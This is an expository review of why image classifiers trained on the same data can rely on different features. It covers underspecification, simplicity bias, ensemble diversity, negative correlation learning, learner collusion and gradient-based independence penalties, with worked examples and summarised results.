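# Training sets of image classifiers that rely on different features

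## Many accurate models for one dataset

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label, such as "bird" or "car". Training fits the program to pictures that people have already labelled, and the fitted program is the model. For many datasets, training could produce any of a large number of models that are about equally accurate but rely on different features of the picture.

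Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* that in ImageNet-9, a set of labelled photographs, both the shape of the bird and the blue background predict the label "bird". A classifier that only checks for blue would do well on such pictures, and so would one that traces the bird's outline. Nothing in the pictures or labels favours either classifier, since someone who wanted to sort photographs by background could have produced the same dataset. The right choice depends on the task. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) note that shape is the relevant feature for recognising birds in street scenes, while it can make sense to prioritise colour for traffic signs.

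### Training, features and input gradients

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, has few steps. The practitioner splits the labelled data at random into a training set and a validation set and picks a type of model, nowadays usually a neural network, which is a function with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. An optimiser then changes the weights in small steps to lower the average loss on the training set:

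$$\mathcal{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ is its label, and $L$ is the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. A common choice of loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. This loss is about 0.11 at $p=0.9$ and 0.69 at $p=0.5$. The validation set is used for decisions that the optimiser does not make, such as the size of the network. The formula does not specify which features of the picture the model should use.

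In this literature, a feature is any property of the input that helps to predict the label, such as an outline, a background colour or one region of the image. Pictures from the same distribution as the training data are in-domain, and pictures from a different one are out-of-distribution. If nearly all the birds in the training pictures have sky behind them, a picture of a bird on a pavement is out-of-distribution. A blue background is then a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used.

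One way to find out which features a model uses is to compute its input gradient, a vector with one entry per pixel that gives how fast the model's output changes as that pixel changes. Take pictures of just two pixels. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a bird's outline is present and 0 otherwise, and let $x_2$ be 1 for a blue background and 0 otherwise. In the training data the two always go together, so only (1, 1), labelled "bird", and (0, 0), labelled "no bird", ever occur. Here are three models whose output is a score, where a positive score means "bird":

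| Model | Input gradient | Score at (1, 1) | Score at (0, 0) | Score at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4x_1-2$ | (4, 0) | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| $4x_2-2$ | (0, 4) | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| $2x_1+2x_2-2$ | (2, 2) | 2 | −2 | 0 |

These models give the same scores on the training data, so they have the same loss. Their gradients with respect to the input differ. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the outline model's score by 0.4 but does not change the background model's score. At (1, 0), a bird away from the sky, the outline model is right, the background model is wrong, and the mixed model's score is exactly on the decision boundary.

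The gradient at a training picture predicts this. Teney and colleagues wrote in the 2021 paper that, to a first approximation, the score at a new picture equals the score at a nearby training picture plus the gradient times the change in the pixels. Training fixes the first term but not the second. Going from (1, 1) to (1, 0) lowers $x_2$ by 1, which lowers the background model's score by 4 and doesn't change the outline model's score. In a real network the gradient varies from picture to picture and describes only small changes, so it gives only a partial account of the features a model uses.

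### The Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman gave this multiplicity its name in 2001, after the Kurosawa film in which several witnesses tell incompatible stories about one crime. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that perform about equally well on the same data. According to Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, Breiman drew attention to how much the importance of each input varied from one such model to the next. They take their formal definition of the Rashomon set from Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019):

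$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \mathbb{E}[L(f(x),y)]\le\mathbb{E}[L(\tilde f(x),y)]+\epsilon\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models considered, $\tilde f$ is a reference model (usually the best one found), $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the population of inputs, and $\epsilon$ is the extra loss allowed. Researchers can't compute the population average, so they use the average over held-out data instead. Some papers drop the reference model and include every model whose loss is below a fixed threshold.

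The size of the set depends heavily on $\mathcal{F}$ and $\epsilon$. Spieker and colleagues trained 100 tree-based models and 116 graph neural networks on real driving scenes, and kept every model that reached at least 95% of the performance of the best model in its class. All 100 tree-based models qualified, compared with 32 of the networks. Researchers can find the entire set for some small interpretable models, but can only sample it for neural networks.

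### In what respect the models differ

Members of a Rashomon set can differ in ways that are easy to confuse. One is giving conflicting answers on in-domain data, which is called predictive multiplicity. If two classifiers each label 90% of ordinary test pictures correctly and never err on the same picture, they disagree on 20% of the pictures. Models can disagree even when they use the same feature. For example, two models that both rely on blueness, but draw the line at slightly different shades, will disagree about pale skies.

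The reverse also happens, where models use different features and answer alike. The outline and background models in the table never disagree in-domain. Teney and colleagues found a realistic case in visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about a photograph. Three of their models gave identical answers to most training and validation questions, and heatmaps of the image regions behind each answer showed them relying on different visual clues. Spieker and colleagues describe a similar finding from Müller and colleagues (2023), who trained models from different starting weights to produce exactly the same outputs on a dataset and still got significant disagreement between the explanations of those outputs. (Heatmaps and explanation methods have errors of their own, so some of the disagreement may come from the method.)

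A task is underspecified when its training data fit several models that behave differently out of distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term a little more broadly, for any training pipeline that could return many predictors with similar in-domain error, and argue that this causes problems when those predictors generalise differently. One of their examples, from genetics, has the same structure as the bird and the sky. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that a model can use any one of a cluster in place of the others. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that differed in which variant stood for each cluster. All of them did about equally well on a British test set that matched the training population, but their performance varied much more on people outside that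 population. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.135, so picking the best model on in-domain data was close to useless for finding one that would transfer.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classification network, on the large photograph collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary validation set was 75.9%, give or take 0.11 points. They report underspecification in every application they studied, including computer vision, and that choices as arbitrary as the seed affected how models behaved under changed conditions.

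D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from another failure, in which the models that are most accurate on the training distribution rely on the wrong feature. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may carry information from the doctor's examination that the rest of the image lacks. If so, a model that ignored the ink would be less accurate on the training distribution, and a search restricted to the most accurate models would never find it. In the bird and sky example, such a search could find a model that uses the outline if the outline alone is enough to determine the label, because that model would be equally accurate, though standard training doesn't favor it.

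### Whether a new random seed is enough

A random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Changing the seed is the easiest way to get a second model, and averaging the outputs of several such models, known as an ensemble, is a routine way to raise accuracy. If new seeds reliably produced models that rely on different features, there would be little need for special training methods to do so. Published results seem to conflict on whether they do.

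Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained networks from different starting weights on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The trained weight vectors were almost perpendicular to each other, and the networks disagreed on more labels than did variants sampled from the neighbourhood of a single trained network. Less accurate networks can disagree more often, so they divided the rate of disagreement by the error rate. The independently trained networks still disagreed more, both on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still attributes the success of ensembles to each seed leading to a separate region of low loss behind a high barrier. The barrier lies on the straight line between two solutions, and Fort and colleagues cite earlier work that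 found curved paths of low loss around it. Disagreement on labels doesn't show that the networks rely on different features, because two networks can make different mistakes with the same feature.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested the use of features directly and found, by contrast, that all four of their networks relied on the same one of two available features. They built each picture from two halves, one above the other. In one class the halves were a handwritten zero from the MNIST digit collection and a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car; in the other they were a handwritten one and a photograph of a truck. The digit alone was enough to tell the classes apart perfectly, and the photograph alone was nearly enough. GoogLeNet, for example, reached 95.4% on the photographs alone. They trained each network on 50,000 of the combined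 pictures. At test time they replaced one half with a random one unrelated to the label and measured how well the network still separated the classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Every network stayed at 1.0 when the photographs were random but fell to between 0.50 and 0.53 when the digits were. The networks had learned the digit and, as far as the test could show, nothing about the vehicles. Other pairs of digits and objects gave the same result.

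Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use the simplest predictive feature and ignore equally predictive complex ones. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. A feature that separates the classes at a single threshold needs one piece, the minimum, while a feature whose two classes alternate in bands along a line needs one for every switch. On artificial data built from such features, the bias reduced in-domain accuracy. Shah and colleagues gave networks one noisy threshold feature that allowed 95% accuracy and 49 banded features that each allowed 100%. The networks used only the noisy feature and got about 95% on test data, even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings.

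Ensembles did not help on a noisier version of the same data. Single networks scored 75%, and so did ensembles of three, five and ten, because every member had learned the same feature and made the same mistakes. People often summarize this result as "ensembles do not fix simplicity bias" without mentioning that the test used artificial vectors. Teney and colleagues provided evidence from images in 2021. They trained 32 networks in each of five runs on collages of four tiles, one of them an MNIST digit, and every network relied on the digit alone.

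*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives an opposing "multi-view" account, which aims to explain why an ensemble is more accurate than its members. Ten ResNet-34 networks that differed only in their random seeds averaged 71.66% accuracy on CIFAR-100, with hardly any spread, and their ensemble reached 76.85%. The paper argues that an object usually has several features that are each enough to classify it, such as a car's wheels and headlights, and that each network learns only some of them.

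In Allen-Zhu and Li's thought experiment, put in terms of cars, 80% of car pictures show both wheels and headlights clearly, 10% show only wheels and 10% only headlights. Early in training, a network learns one of these features, say wheels, and uses it to classify 90% of the pictures correctly. Those pictures then have a loss near zero and hardly change the weights. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the network about headlights, so it memorises them from incidental noise and ends with 100% accuracy on the training set and 90% on new pictures. With a different random seed, the network learns headlights instead half the time, and averaging several networks covers both features. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer convolutional networks on data with this structure, where the ensemble cuts the error to about a fiftieth of a single network's.

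Their evidence for real photographs is less direct. Heatmaps for ten ResNet-34 networks show them using different parts of the same car images, but the comparison covers only a handful of pictures, judged by eye. I think a better test, because it could count against their account, would be to deprive networks of some features and see what an ensemble recovers. They did something close to this.

In one experiment, new networks were trained on only an eighth of the channels in an intermediate layer of an existing network. In one configuration, the accuracy of single networks fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, while the ensemble's fell only from 80.3% to 78.8%. One would expect this if the label can be read from many partly redundant features and different networks learn different ones.

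The two accounts are compatible because they concern different kinds of features. Allen-Zhu and Li assume "symmetric" features, meaning that none is easier to learn than another, so the seed determines which ones a network learns. Shah and colleagues put an easy feature beside hard ones, and networks learn the easy one under every seed. Using the same method on artificial data whose features were all equally simple, they found that networks with different seeds learned different features, and that ensembles of five and ten networks improved accuracy by roughly 15 and 20 points. So changing the seed varies which feature a model learns when the features are similarly difficult, but these experiments show no sign that it makes models learn a complex feature when a much simpler one is available.

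It is harder to say which case applies to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial images because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature, and features are easy to define in spliced pictures. Wheels and headlights are plausibly about equally hard to learn, while blue sky is plausibly much easier than the outline of a bird. Shah and colleagues conjecture that spurious features are simple in general, though they did not test this on natural photographs. If they are right, training with a hundred different random seeds would mostly produce models that detect sky, and finding one that uses the bird's outline would require changing the training objective.

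## Penalising similar predictions

The first methods that changed the training objective to make networks differ used only the networks' outputs. They trained several networks together and added a loss term that rewarded each network for predictions that differed from the others' on the training data. The aim was to make the ensemble more accurate, regardless of which features each network used.

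### Why disagreement lowers an ensemble's error

The argument for disagreement rests on an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived for networks that predict a number. Let $f_1,\dots,f_M$ be the predictions of $M$ networks for one input, $\bar f$ their average and $t$ the correct value. Then

$$(\bar f-t)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}(f_i-t)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

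The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their spread, which is the average squared distance between their predictions and the ensemble's. Suppose the correct value is 1 and two networks predict 0.6 and 1.2. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The ensemble predicts their mean, 0.9. Each network is 0.3 away from that, so the spread is 0.09 and the ensemble's squared error is 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01. If both networks had predicted about 0.68, their average squared error would also be 0.10, but the spread would be zero, so the ensemble's squared error would be 0.10 as well.

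Increasing the spread of the members' predictions only helps if the members' own errors don't grow as fast. Krogh and Vedelsby tried to increase the spread by withholding different training examples from each network. With five networks and 200 examples of a simple square wave, withholding 40 examples from each gave the same ensemble error as withholding none. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes lowered the error and sometimes raised it.

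Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, connect this identity to an older one about what happens over many training runs:

$$\text{expected error}=\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{M}\Big)\text{covariance}$$

Bias is the error that remains in the members' average prediction over all runs. Variance measures how much one network's prediction changes from run to run, and covariance measures how much the networks' predictions change together. For ten networks with no bias and a variance of 1, the expected error of the averaged prediction is 0.1 if their changes are unrelated, 0.55 if the covariance is 0.5, and 1 if they always change together, which is no better than a single network. Averaging removes only the variation that the members don't share, so a penalty that lowers the covariance can help most when the networks vary a lot.

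### Negative correlation learning

Liu and Yao (1999), in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation*, built this idea into training. In negative correlation learning, network $i$ minimises

$$e_i=\tfrac{1}{2}(f_i-t)^2+\lambda\,(f_i-\bar f)\sum_{j\neq i}(f_j-\bar f)$$

The first term is the usual squared error. The second multiplies the network's deviation from the ensemble's average by the sum of the other networks' deviations. Deviations from an average add up to zero, so this product equals $-(f_i-\bar f)^2$, which lowers the loss as the network's prediction moves away from the average. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term.

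Training follows the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's own output, which Liu and Yao give as $(f_i-t)-\lambda(f_i-\bar f)$. Brown and colleagues point out that the derivation contradicts itself, because it treats $\bar f$ as a constant in one step and as an average in the next. By luck the result is still, up to a constant factor, the gradient of a sensible loss, namely half of the average member error minus $\lambda$ times the spread. For the two networks above it works out as follows (a negative gradient means that training raises the prediction):

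| $\lambda$ | Gradient for the network at 0.6 | Gradient for the network at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | −0.25 |

At $\lambda=0$ each network moves towards the correct value, regardless of the other's prediction. At $\lambda=1$ both gradients equal the ensemble's error, so training raises both predictions, including the one that is already too high. The whole set then trains as if it were one large network. *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* attributes the method's tendency to fit noise in the training data to this setting, where training reduces only the ensemble's training error. At $\lambda=1.5$ both predictions move away from the correct value, and they would keep moving apart. Brown and colleagues proved that training has no minimum once $\lambda$ exceeds $M/(M-1)$, which is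 2 for two networks and close to 1 for large ensembles. The last row of the table shows that predictions can diverge even below this limit.

The method worked on the networks of its time when used with care. On a pharmaceutical dataset, Brown and colleagues used it to train twelve networks with six hidden units each and got a mean squared error of 0.587, against 0.769 when they trained the networks independently. The gains were largest for big ensembles of very simple networks and shrank as the individual networks grew. On house prices, the method did worse than the older ensemble methods of bagging, which trains each model on a random resample of the data, and boosting, which trains each model to correct its predecessors' mistakes.

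### The conflict with accuracy in classification

Two numerical predictions can err in opposite directions and cancel, but two labels can't. If two classifiers give a picture different labels, at least one of them is wrong. The pictures on which they disagree are therefore all among the pictures that one or the other gets wrong. If each errs on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, then

$$P(f\neq g)\;\le\;P(f\neq y)+P(g\neq y)\;\le\;2\varepsilon$$

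The two 90% accurate classifiers mentioned earlier, which disagree on 20% of the pictures, are at this limit. Large networks often fit their training set perfectly. When they do, $\varepsilon=0$ on that set and they can't disagree about its labels. The outline model and the background model from the bird example both fit their training data perfectly, so they can disagree on it only if one of them is made wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity implies a similar limit for numerical predictions. The ensemble's squared error can't be negative, so the spread can't exceed the average member error, and networks that fit the training points closely have little spread at those points.

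A penalty can compare the probabilities that classifiers assign instead of their labels, which leaves some room for difference even at perfect accuracy. But using that room can raise the ensemble's loss considerably. Suppose two classifiers both give the correct label a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01. If one of them drops to 0.6, both are still right, but the averaged probability falls to 0.795 and the ensemble's loss rises to 0.23. The members' average loss is now 0.26, and the 0.03 by which it exceeds the ensemble's loss counts as diversity.

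Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, measured how often this happens in practice. They trained 574 ensembles, most of them with four members, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a reduced version of ImageNet. They varied the strength of four diversity terms, including settings that discouraged diversity. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, such as the eight-layer ResNet-8. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, such as ResNet-18, it made 61% worse and did not significantly change another 29%. On ImageNet, three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.49% accuracy with standard training, 71.10% with a moderate reward for diversity and 70.16% with a strong one. Discouraging diversity maintained or improved the performance of 74% of the large-network ensembles but hurt 56% of the small-network ones.

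Abe and colleagues suggest that rewarding diversity harms large classifiers because most of their predictions are confident and correct, and diversity can only make those worse. A standard ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which the reward had produced the most diversity. A training term that affected only the mistakes would have to identify them in advance. Two predictions of this explanation also held: large networks that predict numbers, whose errors can cancel, still benefited from diversity, and classifiers trained with a loss that discourages confidence suffered less.

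For small networks, which are often wrong or unsure, the older intuition that diversity helps an ensemble holds. If three classifiers each err on a different 20% of the pictures, with no overlap, their majority vote is always right, but if all three err on the same 20%, voting doesn't help. Among random forests, which average many decision trees, Abe and colleagues found that the best was also the most diverse. As they made ResNets wider or deeper, better ensembles were at first more diverse, but past a certain size they were less diverse.

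Diversity helped little even when it did not make the individual networks worse. Abe and colleagues also combined networks of different designs but similar quality, drawn from 31 designs for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet. These ensembles did slightly better than ensembles of a single design, but the best ensembles were those with the best members, whose predictions were nearly identical.

All of this concerns the accuracy of the averaged prediction, but someone who wants one model that uses the bird's outline might accept a less accurate average to get it. Abe and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10.1, a second test set for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but that doesn't show what happens when a background stops predicting the label. They didn't test penalties on the networks' gradients or internal features. Their results are strong evidence against rewarding different predictions as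 a way to make large classifiers more accurate, but much weaker evidence about whether it helps find models that use different features.

### Learner collusion

Diversity can also rise without the networks having learned anything different. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) studied joint training, which directly minimises the loss of the ensemble's averaged prediction, the same loss people use to judge an ensemble. In eight comparisons on ImageNet, joint training was 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points less accurate than training each network independently. An ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly.

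They define diversity as the average loss of the members minus the loss of the ensemble, which for squared error is the spread in Krogh and Vedelsby's identity. Joint training therefore amounts to independent training plus a reward for diversity, and a weight $\beta$ on the reward gives every step in between:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\beta}=\text{average member loss}-\beta\times\text{diversity}$$

Independent training is $\beta=0$ and joint training is $\beta=1$. If the networks that predicted 0.6 and 1.2 instead predict 0.4 and 1.4, the average is still 0.9 and the ensemble's error is still 0.01, but the spread rises from 0.09 to 0.25 and the average member error from 0.10 to 0.26. Two identical networks could look diverse in the same way if one added a constant to its predictions and the other subtracted it. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion.

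They tested for it with small networks on four tabular regression datasets. As $\beta$ approached 1, the spread rose sharply, often far above the ensemble's own squared error. They then subtracted from each network its average offset from the ensemble, which leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged. At $\beta=1$ this typically removed around half of the spread. Offsets that vary between inputs may account for more of it, since the correction removes only constant ones. Finally, they dropped between a fifth and three fifths of the networks at random. The error rose sharply near $\beta=1$, as expected if the networks' offsets cancel each other out, but hardly changed at lower values.

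For image classifiers the evidence is less direct. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, joint training left a larger gap between training and test loss than independent training did, and $\beta=1$ gave the worst test accuracy. Collusion would produce both results, but so might other kinds of overfitting. The damage does seem to be concentrated near $\beta=1$. The ImageNet runs of Abe and colleagues used the same loss in different notation, with $\beta$ at 0.5 and 0.9, and lost 0.4 and 1.3 points, against 5.4 points for fully joint training of the same type of network in the other study. (The number of networks and the training details differed, so this is a rough comparison.)

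The loss can favour a bad pair of classifiers over a perfect pair when $\beta>1$. For example, if $\beta=1.5$ and one classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1 while the other gives it one in a million, the average member loss is 6.9 and the ensemble's loss is 0.69. Diversity is then 6.2, and the total is about $6.9 - 1.5 \times 6.2 = -2.4$, whereas two perfect classifiers would score 0. Making the bad classifier even worse lowers the total without limit. Jeffares and colleagues proved that this happens for any loss that can grow without bound.

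### Different predictions and different features

Collusion is an extreme case of a more general mismatch between making different predictions and relying on different features. A reward for diverse predictions can go to two models that both rely on blueness and not to the outline and background models. In *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) created simple datasets with gaps between the points, on which two classifiers can agree about every training point and disagree everywhere in the gaps. When they tried negative correlation learning on these datasets, it shifted the models' boundaries within the training data but not outside it.

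Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, compared the two kinds of difference on photographs. They took 14 ImageNet models of various designs and formed all 364 possible ensembles of three. For each ensemble they measured how often the members differed in whether they classified a picture correctly, and how much they differed in the importance they gave to each pixel. Ensembles whose members disagreed more in their predictions gained less over their best member, while those whose members differed more in pixel importance gained slightly more. The first result is probably partly arithmetic, because by the $2\varepsilon$ bound, models that disagree a lot must include a weak one, and adding a weak model to a strong one rarely helps. The second result is only a correlation, but the two measures clearly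 capture different things.

To separate the outline model from the background model, a penalty must use a quantity that differs between them on the training pictures. One such quantity is the input gradient at those pictures, which is (4, 0) for the outline model and (0, 4) for the background model. These gradients are perpendicular.

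## Penalising aligned input gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made the input gradient part of the training loss to try to stop a network from using inputs an expert knows to be misleading. One of their examples is a model of pneumonia patients that learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk, because patients with asthma in its training data had received better care.

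The expert marks the misleading inputs in a mask $A$, where $A_{nd}$ is 1 if input $d$ should not matter for example $n$ and 0 otherwise. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training then minimises

$$\text{prediction loss}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log p_{nk}\Big)^2$$

Here $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ for example $n$. The second term penalises the network only when its output is sensitive to a marked input.

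Differentiating log probabilities worked best in practice, and the two-class case suggests why. If $p$ is the probability of one class, its gradient is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the underlying score. At $p=0.99$ that is about 1% of the score's gradient, so training could reduce a penalty on it just by making the network more confident. The gradient of the sum of the two classes' log probabilities is $1-2p$ times the score's gradient, so at $p=0.99$ it is still 98% as long as the score's gradient.

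One test of the method added a small grey square to a random corner of every MNIST digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. With standard training, a network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. The same kind of network reached 96% on ordinary MNIST test digits, and marking the squares in the mask raised accuracy on the altered test images from 55% to that level.

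### Masking what the last model used

Often nobody knows in advance which inputs are misleading. For that case Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called find-another-explanation, which builds the mask from earlier models:

1. Train a network without a mask.
2. Compute its input gradient at every training example, and mark each input whose entry is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one. They often used $c=0.67$, which tended to mark 2–5% of the inputs.
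3. Train a new network with the penalty on the marked inputs.
4. Add the inputs that the new network relies on to the mask, and repeat until accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing.

An expert then looks through the models and picks one.

They first tried this on pictures of five by five pixels with two rules built in. In one class, the four corner pixels all had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Networks trained the standard way learned the corner rule whatever the random seed. That rule may be easier to learn, since four equal corners can occur in 4 ways and three different colours in 24. The next network used the top row, and the one after that had no rule left and did no better than guessing. However, they had raised the penalty a thousandfold for this last network, and they warn that such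 a strong penalty may make its accuracy misleading.

On the digits with grey squares, a single round recovered the accuracy of ordinary MNIST without any information about where the squares were. By the last round, some of the networks had started to use the squares again. The procedure also worked on a table that combined iris and tumour measurements. The first network relied on the four iris columns, and later ones had lower training accuracy but higher accuracy on test data without those columns. All of these networks were small, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units.

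On photographs, a mask of this kind can penalise too little or too much. If the first model detects blue sky, the mask may cover only a few per cent of the pixels, and the next model could use the same blue in the rest. The mask also penalises any use of a masked pixel, including uses unlike the first model's. For example, one model might use the sum of two neighbouring pixels, which measures brightness, and another their difference, which detects an edge. Both models need both pixels, so a mask made from the brightness model would also rule out the edge model. Their gradients, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular, so a penalty on aligned gradients would allow both models.

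### Deriving the independence loss

In their later work on locally independent models, Ross and colleagues replaced the masks with such a penalty and trained all the networks at the same time. They derived the penalty from a definition of what it means for two models to generalise differently around one input.

Let $f$ and $g$ be the scores of two models, and let $x_g$ be the point within a small distance $\epsilon$ of an input $x$ where $g$ is highest. The models are locally independent at $x$ if moving from $x$ to $x_g$ leaves $f$ unchanged, and the same holds for every smaller $\epsilon$. The average of $(f(x_g)-f(x))^2$ over the data measures how far the models are from local independence.

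Computing this average exactly would require a search for $x_g$ at every example throughout training. For very small steps there is a shortcut. The gradient of $g$ points in the direction in which $g$ rises fastest, so $x_g\approx x+\epsilon\nabla g(x)$. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats $f$ as a straight line over the short step, then gives

$$f(x_g)-f(x)\approx\epsilon\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla g(x)$$

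The error is therefore proportional to the dot product of the two gradients. A dot product also shrinks when either gradient gets shorter, so networks could lower it by becoming flatter without changing direction. Ross and colleagues found it helpful to divide by the lengths of the gradients, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them. The full training loss is

$$\sum_m\text{prediction loss}(f_m)+\lambda\sum_{l\neq m}\mathbb{E}\big[\cos^2(\nabla f_l(x),\nabla f_m(x))\big]$$

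The second term, the independence loss, is 0 when the gradients are perpendicular and 1 when they point in the same direction. Because of the square, it is also 1 when they point in opposite directions, which makes sense because a model and its negative use the same feature.

Suppose two models have the gradients (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. The dot product is 0.6, so the independence loss is 0.36. A step of 0.1 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) raises the second model's score by 0.1 and the first model's by 0.06. In the bird example, the outline model and the background model have gradients (4, 0) and (0, 4), so their loss is 0. The outline model and the mixed model have gradients (4, 0) and (2, 2), so their loss is 0.5.

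The same cosine comes out of a statistical argument. Add a little random noise $\eta$ to the input, drawn independently for each pixel from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The two scores change by about $\nabla f\cdot\eta$ and $\nabla g\cdot\eta$. The covariance of these changes is $\sigma^2\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla g$, and their variances are $\sigma^2$ times the squared lengths of the gradients, so their correlation is exactly the cosine. The changes are also normally distributed, and for such variables the correlation fixes the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one tells about the other:

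$$I=-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\cos^2)$$

For the gradients (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), this quantity is $-\tfrac12\ln 0.64$, or about 0.22 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is zero when the gradients are perpendicular and grows without limit as they approach parallel.

This independence applies to tiny random changes to one input. Across the training set, the background model's score can still be predicted from the outline model's score. Both models can classify every training picture correctly and be locally independent at each one. If the data allow it, this penalty can therefore reach its best value at perfect accuracy, unlike a reward for different predictions.

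The number of different models that can be found depends on the dataset. If the data completely determine the decision boundary, there is only one. When the input has $D$ dimensions, at most $D$ gradients can all be perpendicular to each other, so two-dimensional data allow at most two models. This limit hardly matters for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 dimensions.

### Tests on two-dimensional and tabular data

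Ross and colleagues tested the loss on small networks with one hidden layer of 256 units. None of the data were photographs.

On the two-dimensional datasets with gaps, new random seeds gave essentially identical models. The independence loss gave models with clearly different boundaries even at very low values of $\lambda$. At higher values the boundaries became completely perpendicular, which slightly reduced accuracy on one of the datasets.

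It was much harder to choose $\lambda$ for negative correlation learning. At low $\lambda$ the two models had the same boundary, and from $\lambda=2$ upwards one of them did no better than chance. This matches the limit Brown and colleagues proved for two networks, although their proof was for numerical predictions. To get two usable models that differed at all, Ross and colleagues had to search for the highest $\lambda$ between 1 and 2 at which both models were at least 90% accurate on the training data, narrowing the interval ten times.

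They then compared several methods on five standard tables of data with two classes each. In addition to the usual random split, they used an extrapolation split, where they trained on the half of the examples closest to the average and tested on examples from the outer half. They scored the ensembles by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The table gives some of the averages over ten runs that Ross and colleagues report:

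| Dataset | Random split: new seeds | Random split: independence loss | Extrapolation: new seeds | Extrapolation: negative correlation | Extrapolation: independence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ionosphere | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Sonar | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| SPECTF | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Electricity | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

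On random splits, the method made little difference. On extrapolation splits, it helped a lot on two datasets and hardly or not at all on the other three. The differences on SPECTF, a dataset of numerical features from heart scans, were well within the spread between runs, which was 0.05 or more.

Tuning may explain part of the extrapolation results. Ross and colleagues chose the ensemble size and $\lambda$ on validation examples that also came from the outer half of the data, and someone who doesn't know how conditions will change has no such examples. The independence loss also had 80 settings to choose from, while new seeds had five. But tuning can't be the whole explanation, because negative correlation learning had the same 80 settings and gained less.

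These experiments also compared the gradients of networks that differed only in their seed. The average squared cosine was between 0.8 and 1.0 on every dataset, so the gradients pointed in almost the same direction. With the independence loss, the average rounded to zero on all five extrapolation splits.

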